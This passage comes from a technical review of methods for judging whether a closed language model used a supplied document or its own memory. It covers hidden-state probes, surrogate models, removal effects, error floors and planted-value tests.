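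2. They tested whether the model could produce the name without seeing it. One test was a direct question, one was a short dialogue in which a speaker can't remember the name, and one was the passage cut off just before the name. If any of the tests worked, the name counted as known.
3. If the name was known, GPT-4o mini rewrote the passage to remove every mention of it, so the model would have to recall it. If the name was unknown, it stayed in the passage and a different name was removed.
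4. They added an unfinished sentence that called for the name, let the model complete it, and recorded the model's hidden states.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model without any hand labelling. The rule in the second step is deliberately one-sided because an unknown name should be one the model can't recall. Otherwise, the answer in an example labelled "read from the passage" might have come from either the passage or the model's memory.

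A classifier trained on hidden states to detect some property is usually called a *probe*. The main probe here takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all layers at one position and computes

$$p = \sigma\Big(u \cdot \sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell\, h^{(\ell)} + b\Big),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the model recalled the name and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the vector $u$, the constant $b$ and the layer weights $\lambda_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1.

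At the last token of the name, this probe had a Macro-F1 between 0.935 and 0.958, and a small neural network reached 0.961 on Mistral. At the first generated token, the simple probe scored 0.912 to 0.922. A probe restricted to the last layer scored lower, at 0.835 to 0.904. The most useful layers were around the middle or somewhat above it (14 to 21, in models with 28 or 32 layers). CORTEX reads only the last layer, so it may be missing useful information, although its target is different.

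Without retraining, the simple probe was right on 94% to more than 99% of the questions in two other datasets. However, each dataset contains only one kind of answer. Every SQuAD prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no WebQuestions prompt included a passage, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly on both.

Boer and colleagues tested whether the probe was simply detecting the presence of a passage by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it wasn't. In a harder test, the irrelevant passage contained the answer word for word. The simple probe's accuracy on Llama fell to 0.724, and the neural network's fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. The neural network had apparently learned to detect when a name was repeated, a cue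 the simple probe relied on less.

The probe could easily use the repeated name as a shortcut because of how Boer and colleagues made the examples. The passage contained the name in every example where the model read it, and in none where the model recalled it. The model also knew the name only in the recall examples. The topics differed slightly between the two groups as well. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, well below the probe's score but clearly above chance.

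The pharmacist is most interested in cases where the model already knows the interaction and the report also states it, but the probe's training data exclude these cases. Boer and colleagues ran the probe on questions with both sources available, and it classified 87.1% of the answers as read from the passage. They conclude that models overwhelmingly prefer the passage. They may be right, but the real source of those answers is unknown, and a probe that reacts to repeated names would give a similar figure.

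All these tests use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Boer and colleagues list this as a limitation, because each model needs its own probe and often a new one after retraining. An outsider can't train a probe on a closed model. They could train one on the surrogate's own answers and apply it to a replay of the closed model's answer, but the probe would then classify how the surrogate processes the text. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) notes that an output alone isn't verifiable evidence of the computation that produced it.

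### Traces of training exposure

Yu and colleagues instead approach the same problem by testing whether a model's hidden states react differently to a document that was in its training data. Their method, *Computational Reality Monitoring*, is named after research on how people tell memories of real events from things they imagined.

The method runs a model with and without a document and computes the difference between the two hidden states at the last token, much as CORTEX does at every answer token. It then reduces the difference at each selected layer to a single number:

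$$s_\ell = \left(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\right) \cdot v_\ell .$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the direction in which the differences vary most, estimated from 100 examples. This leaves 10 to 23 numbers per document, depending on the model. A logistic regression uses them to predict whether the document was in the training data.

The main tests used short passages from WikiMIA, a collection in which the "seen" passages come from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. Across nine open models, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability of the passage alone reached at most 0.60. Comparing the two generated texts, or the next-token probabilities behind them, added almost nothing to the hidden states. (The individual figures need some caution, since the paper gives both 0.778 and 0.957 for Llama-3.1-8B on this collection.)

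A variant that chooses $v_\ell$ using the labels scored higher, at 0.97 to 0.98 on three models. But Yu and colleagues calculated this direction from 100 labelled examples and included the same examples in the evaluation, so the improvement is probably overstated.

They say their method doesn't establish the source of any single answer. A model may read a document from the prompt even if it saw that document in training, and if it didn't, it may have learned the same facts elsewhere. Even if the warfarin report was in the training data, the method doesn't show whether the model answered from memory.

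The method may not detect training exposure either. The seen and unseen passages in WikiMIA come from different years, and hidden states could reflect that difference even in a model that had read neither group. Yu and colleagues checked that the result holds when the two groups cover similar topics, but this doesn't remove the difference in date. On another collection, MIMIR, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55. They attribute this to its seen and unseen documents coming from different sources, which is hard to accept because a difference in source should make the groups easier to separate. They also report an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 on passages from books, so the dates in WikiMIA can't fully explain the method's results.

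Outsiders face a further difficulty because the result applies to the model whose hidden states the method reads. Using the method on a surrogate would at best indicate whether the surrogate's training data included the warfarin report, and the closed model's training data may be quite different.

### Hidden states also reveal the author

A surrogate's hidden states contain information about the answer that has nothing to do with the documents, including which model wrote it. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, use this to identify the model behind an online service. They collected the responses of 100 models to 500 prompts, mostly about software engineering, and had an open model read each prompt and response. From the hidden states $h_t$ at the $T$ response tokens they computed two vectors,

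$$z_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t, \qquad z_1 = \frac{\sqrt2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{T}\left(t+\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

The first is the average hidden state. The second weights the first half of the response positively and the second half negatively, so it measures how the hidden states change from beginning to end. A linear classifier then chooses among the 100 models.

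With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, its hidden states for a single response were enough to identify the model that wrote it 50.4% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. With 100 responses from the same model, accuracy rose to 96.2%. A text classifier that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 33.0% from one response. Leaving out the prompt made almost no difference (48.1% without it and 47.6% with it, averaged over four readers), so the clues to authorship are in the response itself and don't depend on its relation to the prompt.

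A readout trained on answers from several models can score well just by recognising which model wrote each answer. Suppose a training set has 1,000 answers from each of two models, and model A used its documents in 900 of its answers and model B in 300. A readout that labels every answer from A "used" and every answer from B "unused" would be right on 1,600 of the 2,000 answers. Its AUROC would be 0.81, although it has learned nothing about document use. But an outsider normally wants to audit one closed model, and on either model alone this readout would label every answer the same way, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

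CORTEX could be affected in this way, because its training and test answers come from the same mixture of models. If one of RAGTruth's six models makes up facts much more often than the others, recognising that model's style helps to find unsupported tokens. Subtracting the hidden states computed without the documents may remove some of the information about style, since both replays contain the same answer. But the documents' effect on a hidden state also depends on the answer's wording, so some of that information could remain. Furumai and colleagues didn't test for this.

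The signature is weaker in short responses and in mathematical proofs. With 100 responses, Liu and colleagues' classifier was 96.2% accurate on full responses, but 50.5% accurate on only the first 64 tokens of each and 15.9% on the first 32. A short factual answer therefore probably carries less information about which model wrote it than a long one. On mathematical proofs, accuracy was 33.0%. But the classifier had to choose among 100 models and wasn't retrained on the new material, and separating only six models, or two, is much easier. With 100 full responses, it only confused models of the same family, so telling a GPT model from a Llama model should be easier still.

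Boer and colleagues avoid the problem by training each probe on one model's answers. For a collection with answers from several models, one check is to calculate the AUROC separately for each model's answers. It should stay high if the readout detects document use, but fall towards 0.5 if the readout detects authorship. A stricter check is to leave one model's answers out of the training data and test on them. Both checks are possible with RAGTruth, which records the model that wrote each answer.

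## Whether a verdict from the surrogate holds for the closed model

The surrogate gives the same scores whether the closed model copied its answer from the documents or recalled the same words, which sets a lower limit on how often its verdicts are wrong.

### The error floor

Let $T$ be the full recorded text (prompt, documents and answer). Among all cases with the same text $t$, let $p(t)$ be the share in which the closed model used the document. A surrogate method has to give all these cases the same verdict. The verdict "used" is wrong in a share $1 - p(t)$ of them, and the verdict "unused" is wrong in a share $p(t)$. Even the better verdict is therefore wrong in the smaller of the two shares, and averaging over all texts gives

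$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(p(T),\, 1 - p(T)\big)\big].$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side the *Bayes error*. Suppose 1,000 recorded cases have the same prompt and answer, and the closed model used the document in 600 of them. Giving the verdict "used" for every case is wrong 400 times and giving "unused" is wrong 600 times, so any verdict is wrong on at least 40% of these cases. A larger surrogate or a better readout cannot lower this minimum, because it only changes how the method gets from the text to the verdict.

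The error floor is lower for less ambiguous texts. If half of all answers have a floor of 0.40, and the other half are worded so unusually that 98% of them came from the document, the overall floor is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21. The floor is highest where the document repeats what the closed model may already be able to state without it, as in the pharmacist's case.

The value of $p(t)$ depends on which cases the verdict should cover. A single model with fixed weights always processes the same tokens in the same way, so with a complete record $p(t)$ would be 0 or 1 and the floor would be zero. The floor rises above zero when the record leaves something out, such as hidden reasoning, a system prompt, or which version of the model wrote the answer. Even a floor of zero helps an outsider very little, because a readout can't learn which texts correspond to internal use in a particular closed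 model without labelled examples from that model, which an outsider can't get.

The error floor applies to internal use and counterfactual dependence, but not to support or reach. A careful reader can judge support and reach from the text alone, so a surrogate could in principle judge them perfectly. Evidence from the closed model itself, such as log-probabilities or its answers to altered prompts, can lower the floor because the verdict then depends on more than the text.

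### Facts that only the closed model knows

The floor doesn't indicate which kind of error is more common. If the surrogate is small, false attributions are probably more common, because the closed model will often have learned facts that the surrogate hasn't.

The likelihood difference shows why. Let $\Delta_S$ be the surrogate's difference between the log-probabilities of the answer with and without the document, and let $\Delta_C$ be the closed model's. Subtracting one from the other gives

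$$\Delta_S - \Delta_C = \log\frac{p_S(y \mid q, d)}{p_C(y \mid q, d)} + \log\frac{p_C(y \mid q)}{p_S(y \mid q)}.$$

If both models can copy the answer from the document, the first term is close to zero. The second term measures how much more likely the closed model is than the surrogate to give the answer without the document. Suppose both models give the village mayor's name a probability of 0.95 with the newsletter. Without the newsletter, the closed model's probability is 0.90 and the surrogate's is 0.001. Then $\Delta_C$ is 0.05 and $\Delta_S$ is 6.86. The newsletter made little difference to the closed model's answer, but judging by the surrogate, the answer would seem to depend on it almost entirely.

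The bias isn't certain, because a weak surrogate may also be worse at finding the name in a long document, which makes the first term negative and offsets some of the error. The opposite error is possible if the surrogate was trained more recently than the closed model. It may have learned a new mayor's name and be able to give the name without the newsletter, so the test misses the closed model's reliance on the newsletter. Attention and hidden states probably have the same bias as the likelihood difference, since a surrogate that hasn't learned a name has to get it from the document, but this is a conjecture.

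Tests against labels for whether a document supports an answer can't reveal the bias, because support doesn't depend on what either model has learned. Tan and colleagues' surrogate for GPT-4.1 mini had only 0.6 billion parameters, so it probably lacked many facts that GPT-4.1 mini had learned, but that gap doesn't affect whether a financial report supports an answer.

### Verdicts on reach carry over well

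The best evidence that verdicts transfer comes from Sightline, the attention readout trained on labels for reach. Xu and colleagues treated each of their four open models in turn as closed and ran its answers through the other three as surrogates. Each surrogate kept the readout and cut-off learned on its own answers, so classifying the closed model's answers required no labels for that model. The scores are Macro-F1, out of 100.

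| Reader | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by Granite 4.2 3B | Answers by Gemma 4 E2B | Answers by Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

Across the twelve pairs of different models, surrogate reading scored between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the writer's reading of its own answers, and 0.4 points lower on average. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, all three differences could be due to chance, although the 95% confidence intervals allow for a loss of up to 3.3 points. Qwen3-8B also scored 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than a simple method that looks for the longest string shared by the input and the answer, so the readout detects much more than copied words.

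The scores depend more on which model reads the answers than on whether that model wrote them. Nemotron scores between 81 and 83 on every model's answers, and lowest on its own. Models are barely better at reading their own answers than other models' answers, though they should be clearly better if the readout detected something specific to the writer's computation. Retraining Qwen3-8B's readout on labels for the other models' answers didn't improve it. Both results make sense if the readout detects reach, which depends on the text and not on the model that wrote it.

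Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given reader, the attention on a document depends only on the prompt and the recorded answer. The error floor therefore applies to Sightline if someone takes its verdict as a claim about whether the closed model used the documents internally.

None of the four models is closed, the largest has eight billion parameters, and all of them answered without intermediate reasoning. A much larger model might combine figures from several tables in a way that a small reader can't follow, so the reader might miss an input that reached the answer. The results suggest that verdicts on whether an input reached the answer transfer between small models. It is plausible that they also transfer to the best closed models, but that is untested here.

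### Removal effects carry over only partly

Chlenski and colleagues measured something closer to counterfactual dependence, and they included models that really are closed. They used tasks with a few fixed answers. In their main dataset, BoolQ, each prompt contains a passage and a question about it, and the model has to answer "true" or "false". Its preference is then a single number, the *log-odds*

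$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x).$$

Positive log-odds favour "true". The *removal effect* of sentence $i$ is the decrease in log-odds when that sentence is deleted from the prompt, $\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$.

For each pair of models, they measured agreement in two ways. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the two models' log-odds over 3,270 prompts. *Attribution fidelity* is the $r^2$ between their removal effects over 27,516 pieces of those prompts, mostly sentences. An $r^2$ of 0.4 means a straight line predicting one model's values from the other's accounts for 40% of their variation.

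The median $r^2$ between open and closed models was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for removal effects. The $r^2$ for removal effects ranged from 0.031 to 0.555, so the choice of surrogate matters a great deal. When Chlenski and colleagues used the surrogate's average attention to predict the closed model's removal effects, the median $r^2$ was 0.001.

These medians cover 30 pairs, but half the pairs involve large Llama models that the researchers accessed through a hosted interface and counted as closed. The other half involve GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

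Random variation doesn't explain why agreement on removal effects is only modest. When the researchers reran the hosted models, the results were consistent enough to allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.91 for every pair. Some of the agreement is trivial, because deleting the question pushes every model away from its answer, whatever the passage says. Counting only passage sentences, which correspond to the supplied documents, removes this effect and gives a median $r^2$ of 0.365 between open and closed models. A correlation of that size, about 0.6, is useful across many sentences but unreliable for any single one.

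The $r^2$ measure also can't detect the knowledge gap. Suppose removing each of three sentences has effects of 1, 2 and 3 in the surrogate and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the closed model. The $r^2$ is 1, although every effect is ten times larger in the surrogate. A fixed cut-off between "used" and "unused" could then give opposite verdicts for the two models. A high $r^2$ supports a ranking of sentences, but a verdict also requires calibrating the size of the effects.

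### What changes when the true answer is held fixed

Chlenski and colleagues wrote in their ICML 2026 abstract that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on removal effects, since models often give the same answer for different reasons. Their revised paper qualifies this by attributing much of the agreement on predictions to mixing questions whose answer is "true" with ones whose answer is "false".

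A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +10 on true questions and −10 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group, and that within each group one model's log-odds are unrelated to the other's. If the groups are the same size, the difference between them contributes a variance of 100, which the models share, and the spread within them contributes 25, which they don't. The correlation is 100/125 = 0.8, and it comes entirely from the difference between true and false questions. That gives an $r^2$ of 0.64, close to the observed 0.669.

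Removal effects largely avoid this problem because they compare a model with itself on the same question. The table gives the medians for open and closed models on different groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Predictions ($r^2$) | Removal effects ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models correct | 0.881 | 0.531 |
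| Both correct, answer is "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both correct, answer is "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Holding the true answer fixed removes most of the gap, and the gap reverses when both models also answer correctly. This weakens the claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. But the figure for removal effects is the one that matters for a surrogate, and it stays between about 0.3 and 0.5 in every row.

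Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across 55 pairs of models, the pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, agreed poorly with all the others, including the larger Qwen models, which is a reason to be careful with very small surrogates.

Agreement falls when the deletions are smaller. The median agreement on removal effects over all pairs was 0.451 for sentences but 0.168 for single words, although the single-word median for predictions was 0.719. The drop was just as large between open models, whose results don't vary from run to run, so noise isn't the cause. Whole documents are larger than sentences, so agreement on them may well be higher, but the removal tests covered only sentences and words.

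These measurements can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier, so the hosted model had evidently changed.

### Which answers a surrogate explains

Chlenski and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts a surrogate will explain well. They defined a surrogate's *support* as the most its answer weakens when any single sentence is deleted from the passage. They ranked the prompts by Qwen 2.5-14B's support, then checked how often the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen's answer also had the largest effect on GPT-4o's.

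The two models had the same top sentence on 82% of the prompts in the top third, and on 47% of the rest. In the top third, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, so much of the agreement can be achieved without a surrogate. The results were similar for five other hosted models, and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. Ranking prompts by the surrogate's confidence instead didn't improve the match for any of the twelve pairs.

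High support mostly occurs when one sentence states the answer. The surrogate answered "true" on 82 to 86% of the prompts in the top third by support. An answer of "false" often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't show that. If the pharmacist's report doesn't mention an antibiotic and the closed model answers "no known interaction", this method is unlikely to find the reason for that answer.

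The surrogate is also poor at explaining errors it doesn't share. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models had the same top sentence on 66 to 80% of the high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly, the figure was only 40 to 49%. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who often most want to explain the closed model's errors.

The match rate also doesn't measure the size of the effects. Some sentence always ranks first, even if deleting it barely changes GPT-4o's answer, so an 82% match doesn't mean that GPT-4o depended on the passage in 82% of cases.

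### How both results can be right

The two papers measured different things, so their findings about attention can both be right even though they seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy from a surrogate as from the model that wrote the answer, while Chlenski and colleagues found that a surrogate's attention barely predicts a closed model's removal effects.

A readout trained on reach and a predictor of removal effects have different targets. In the Paris example, the document reaches the answer, but removing it has almost no effect. The readout should therefore classify the document as used, while a good predictor should estimate an effect close to zero.

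The papers also use attention differently. Sightline weights every head separately, whereas Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads and layers. They also tried taking the maximum and following attention from layer to layer. Averaging within each layer made Sightline much less accurate, so averaging over the whole model probably reduces accuracy even more.

The figure of 0.001 also has a simpler explanation. A removal effect is positive if the sentence favoured "true" and negative if it favoured "false", but attention is never negative, so average attention can't distinguish strong support for one answer from strong support for the other. The relationship was stronger, though still weak, when Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects. An open model's average attention then explained 20% of the variation in another model's effects over whole prompts,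 and 12 to 14% on passage sentences.

Hidden states did better in this test. The researchers measured how far the surrogate's final hidden state moved when they deleted each passage sentence. This distance explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's removal effects, and 39.8% after they allowed for sentence length. CORTEX also compares final hidden states with and without the documents, so this is some evidence that such comparisons contain information about other models. However, the distance doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured.

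Neither paper tests whether a trained readout over separate heads can predict another model's removal effects. An experiment could settle this as follows:

1. Choose a model that returns log-probabilities, and have it answer questions that have short fixed answers and come with several documents.
2. Replace each document with irrelevant text of the same length, and record how much the probability of the original answer changes. Also label whether each document reaches the answer.
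3. Have a surrogate replay the answers, and compute three scores for each document: the average attention, Sightline's readout trained on reach, and a second readout that uses the same features but learns to predict the surrogate's own removal effects.
4. Compare how well each score predicts the answering model's removal effects, with separate results for questions that it can answer without the documents.

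If the second readout predicts the answering model's effects well, averaging was the main problem, and one model's attention can be evidence of counterfactual dependence in another. If it predicts the surrogate's effects but not the answering model's, the two models depend on different text, and Sightline's success is limited to reach. The questions that only the answering model can answer without documents would show how large the knowledge gap is. The experiment wouldn't settle whether the answering model used a document internally, because replacing a document can leave the answer unchanged even if the model copied from it.

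### Screening a surrogate before using it

Agreement varies so much between models and prompts that an outsider should test a surrogate before relying on it. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called *screen-and-apply*, to save money. Standard methods explain one answer by altering the input about 1,000 times and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. Doing this for 50 GPT-4o answers takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. A small open model can process the altered inputs for far less, but its explanations are useful here only if they also hold for GPT-4o. The method uses the surrogate's outputs, not its internals.

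The first stage tests the surrogate once for each task. For an input $x_i$, let $q_{\text{own}}(x_i)$ be the quality of an explanation made with the expensive model itself, and let $q_{\text{sur}}(x_i)$ be the quality of one made with the surrogate. The surrogate should reach at least 90% of the expensive model's quality, so the test uses the differences

$$d_i = q_{\text{sur}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{own}}(x_i).$$

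After each new input, Liu and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average difference. They accept the surrogate if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise they add another input, and they reject the surrogate if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs.

The second stage checks each input separately and uses the surrogate's explanation if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, the expensive model has to process the altered inputs itself. Results on BoolQ support this check, since the models agreed more on removal effects when both were correct, and surrogates were poor at explaining errors they didn't share.

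Liu and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions. Its precision ranged from 94.1 to 100%, and its recall from 76.1 to 97.2%. Precision here is the share of accepted surrogates that reached the 90% standard on the task, so it doesn't measure how often explanations name the right part of the prompt. Checking the interval after every input raises the chance of a wrong decision above the nominal 5%, because each check is another chance to stop too early, though the measured precision suggests that this did little harm.

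The value of the screening depends on how it measures quality. Liu and colleagues use *fidelity*, the share of altered inputs for which the explanation correctly predicts the expensive model's output. This measure also rewards predicting that nothing will change. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 900 of 1,000 altered prompts. An explanation that gives every document zero weight always predicts the original answer, so its fidelity is 90%. If GPT-4o's own explanation has a fidelity of 95%, the zero-weight explanation reaches 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of that value and passes the screening, even though it identifies no influential documents.

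On high-school chemistry questions, explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's outputs 58.6% of the time overall and 73.4% of the time when the two models agreed on the original answer. For Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the figures were 49.5% and 69.4%. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%. Some of the improvement when the models agreed is probably automatic, since an explanation for an answer that differs from GPT-4o's will also predict a different answer to many slightly altered questions.

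Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by using the explanations to shorten prompts. They removed worked examples, starting with those an explanation ranked lowest, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 45.9% of the examples in random order, 55.4% using surrogate explanations, and 60.5% using GPT-4o's own explanations. They reported that the surrogates reached 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations, but on these averages random removal already reaches 76%. The surrogates achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did. This is good evidence that surrogate rankings of worked examples carry over to GPT-4o, but the test did not cover documents that contain an answer.

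An outsider who has only recorded answers can't run the first stage, because it requires the closed model's outputs for thousands of altered prompts. The second stage requires only the recorded answer and the surrogate's own answer. An outsider who is allowed to send altered prompts would do better to keep the sequential test but change the measure of quality, for example by averaging the accuracy on altered prompts that changed the closed model's answer with the accuracy on those that didn't. The empty explanation is right on all 900 unchanged answers and wrong on all 100 changed ones, so it scores 50%. If GPT-4o's own explanation is right on 890 of the unchanged answers and 60 of the changed ones, it scores about 79%, and the empty explanation fails the test.

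## Establishing whether the closed model really used a document

An outsider can count a detector's errors only on cases where the correct verdict is already known. A careful reader can determine that verdict for support and reach. Counterfactual dependence and internal use are facts about the closed model, so the outsider has to choose questions whose answers reveal them or use open models instead.

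### Planted values

The outsider can be most certain that the closed model used a document when the document contains something the model can't have learned in training. Suppose the outsider invents a six-digit reference number, inserts it into the pharmacist's safety report and asks the model for it. Without using the report, the model has about a one in a million chance of giving the right number. If the answer contains the number, and the number appears nowhere else in the prompt, the model relied on the report in all four senses. But this proves only that the model used one sentence, and it may have ignored the other thirty-nine pages.

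Xu and colleagues tested Sightline, their attention readout, this way. For each of four open models, they built 150 prompts, each with a unique name, word, number or web address in one input. The value appeared word for word in 476 outputs (113, 137, 100 and 126 for the four models), and Sightline classified the input as used in every one of these cases.

Finding no misses doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

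$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 2.2% for 137 cases and just under 3% for 100, so Xu and colleagues can put each model's miss rate on such cases below 3%.

These cases make a detector look more accurate than it is, though, because the document was used in every one. A detector that always answers "used" would also have found all 476, so the test doesn't measure false attributions. A plain text search would have found them too, since Xu and colleagues kept only the outputs that contained the value. Some of the other 124 outputs may have reworded the value or based a decision on it, which is harder to detect.

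On a harder set of 84 inputs, Sightline missed 17, or about 20%. These inputs had affected Qwen3-8B's confident outputs, but a single replacement had failed to reveal their influence. The planted values weren't easy for every method to find, since AttnTrace found only 34 to 76% of them, depending on the model. But in all these tests the models read their own outputs, so the results don't give a miss rate for a surrogate reading another model's outputs.

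### Asking the closed model again

An outsider who may send new prompts can measure counterfactual dependence directly by asking the same question without the document and comparing the answers. Most closed models choose each token partly at random, so one new answer isn't enough. Suppose a model names Elena Moretti as the mayor in 60% of its answers, with or without the newsletter. If the recorded answer names her, a single new answer without the newsletter will still differ 40% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the newsletter mattered.

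The remedy is to ask the model many times with the newsletter and many times without it, and to compare how often her name appears. With 20 answers of each kind, chance can shift the difference by about 30 percentage points in either direction (at 95% confidence). Reducing that to 10 points takes about 185 answers of each kind. Alternating between the two prompts is safer than finishing one first, because the provider may update the model partway through.

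The outsider also has to decide what to put in the document's place. Irrelevant text of the same length keeps the prompt's structure, but it can affect the answer too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on six models in which an added passage made the models disregard an answer from training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. If the mayor's name disappears when an article about medieval poetry replaces the newsletter, the cause may be the article rather than the loss of the newsletter. Also asking the question without any documents helps to tell which. If the name comes back, the closed model didn't need the newsletter to produce it.

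Xu and colleagues regenerated Qwen3-8B's outputs for 906 inputs with each input removed, replaced by text that a language model had written, and replaced by values from three other prompts. They needed only one output each time because they set the model to output the most probable token at every step, which an outsider may not be able to do with a closed model.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

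If the interface returned enough probabilities, repeated sampling would be unnecessary. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, run the same model with and without the retrieved passages and compare its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Writing $P_i$ for the probabilities at position $i$ with the passages and $Q_i$ for those without them, the score is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, summed over the first $T$ positions of the answer:

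$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{v} P_i(v) \ln \frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}.$$

In the earlier example, the newsletter raises the probability of "Elena" from 0.002 to 0.80. If all other tokens are counted as one, that position contributes 4.47 to the score. If a document instead raises "Paris" from 0.998 to 0.999, the contribution is about 0.0003. RePCS treats a low score as a sign that the model answered from memory. Its cut-off is the 5th percentile of the scores on 500 questions that the model should be able to answer only from the passages.

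The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, although Le and colleagues call it black-box. Closed interfaces that return probabilities usually give them only for the chosen token and a few likely alternatives. The two runs also generate their answers separately, so the divergence can be large even when the answers agree, for example if one begins "The mayor is" and the other "Elena Moretti is".

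The researchers tested RePCS on 10,000 questions about wireless networks. Half the questions had answers in a fixed database that stood in for the training data. The other half required new measurements added later. RePCS had an AUROC of 0.918, but at the cut-off that caught 95% of the "memorised" questions, it also flagged 35.8% of the rest.

These labels record where an answer was available. Le and colleagues don't report checking whether the three models they tested had memorised the database, and even a model that had memorised it could have read the answer from the passages. The 0.918 therefore measures how well the divergence separates two kinds of question, and is much weaker evidence about what the models used.

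### When memory is enough

Removing a document can leave the answer unchanged because the model had no use for it, or because the model already has the same fact in its weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) separated these explanations in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by controlling what a model had stored. They trained three open models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, on cybersecurity texts and scored passages from the prompt before and after the training.

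After the training, three methods based on the answer's probability gave lower scores, including ContextCite and a fast approximation of leave-one-out removal. The passages were as relevant as before, but removing one affected the answer less because the model had also learned its content. The scores from a fourth method, which uses hidden states, changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts held back from training. They adapted all four methods to predict which passages the model had trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

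The experiment shows that a low removal score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that it was redundant. So if the closed model gives the same warning without the warfarin report, we still don't know whether it read page 12 for its original answer. The experiment doesn't show that the methods misjudged where the answers came from, because the labels record whether a passage was in the training texts, and a model can read a passage from the prompt even if it has already learned it.

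### When the document is altered

Altering the document can show that the closed model used the altered version, but not that it used the original. Suppose the outsider changes "Elena Moretti" to "Marco Rossi" in the newsletter and asks again. If the model now answers "Marco Rossi", and never does so without the newsletter, it must have used the altered version. The original answer could still have come from memory. The model may have compared the original newsletter with the name it had stored and, because the two matched, given the stored name. The altered newsletter conflicts with the stored name, and the model may then give the newsletter's name instead.

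Some evidence suggests that models process contradiction and agreement differently. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave two small models pairs of documents with incompatible answers, and found a direction in the hidden states that indicated which document the answer came from. In one model, 51.5% of answers came from the second document. Pushing the hidden states along this direction raised that share to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%.

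They also identified a small set of feed-forward neurons that contribute to this direction. These neurons contributed more when the documents contradicted each other than when the documents agreed or there was only one. At least part of the mechanism for choosing a source is therefore less active when there is no conflict. The two models have only about a billion parameters each, and the conflict was between two documents rather than between a document and the model's memory, so this is suggestive evidence at best for a large closed model.

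Brink, Boer and Ulmer make the same objection to experiments in which a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. They argue that such experiments confuse the source of an answer with the way the model resolves a conflict. Their own probe, trained without conflicts, had a Macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on its usual test but only 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts that contradicted what the model had stored. (The subject matter was also different, so conflict may not explain the whole drop.)

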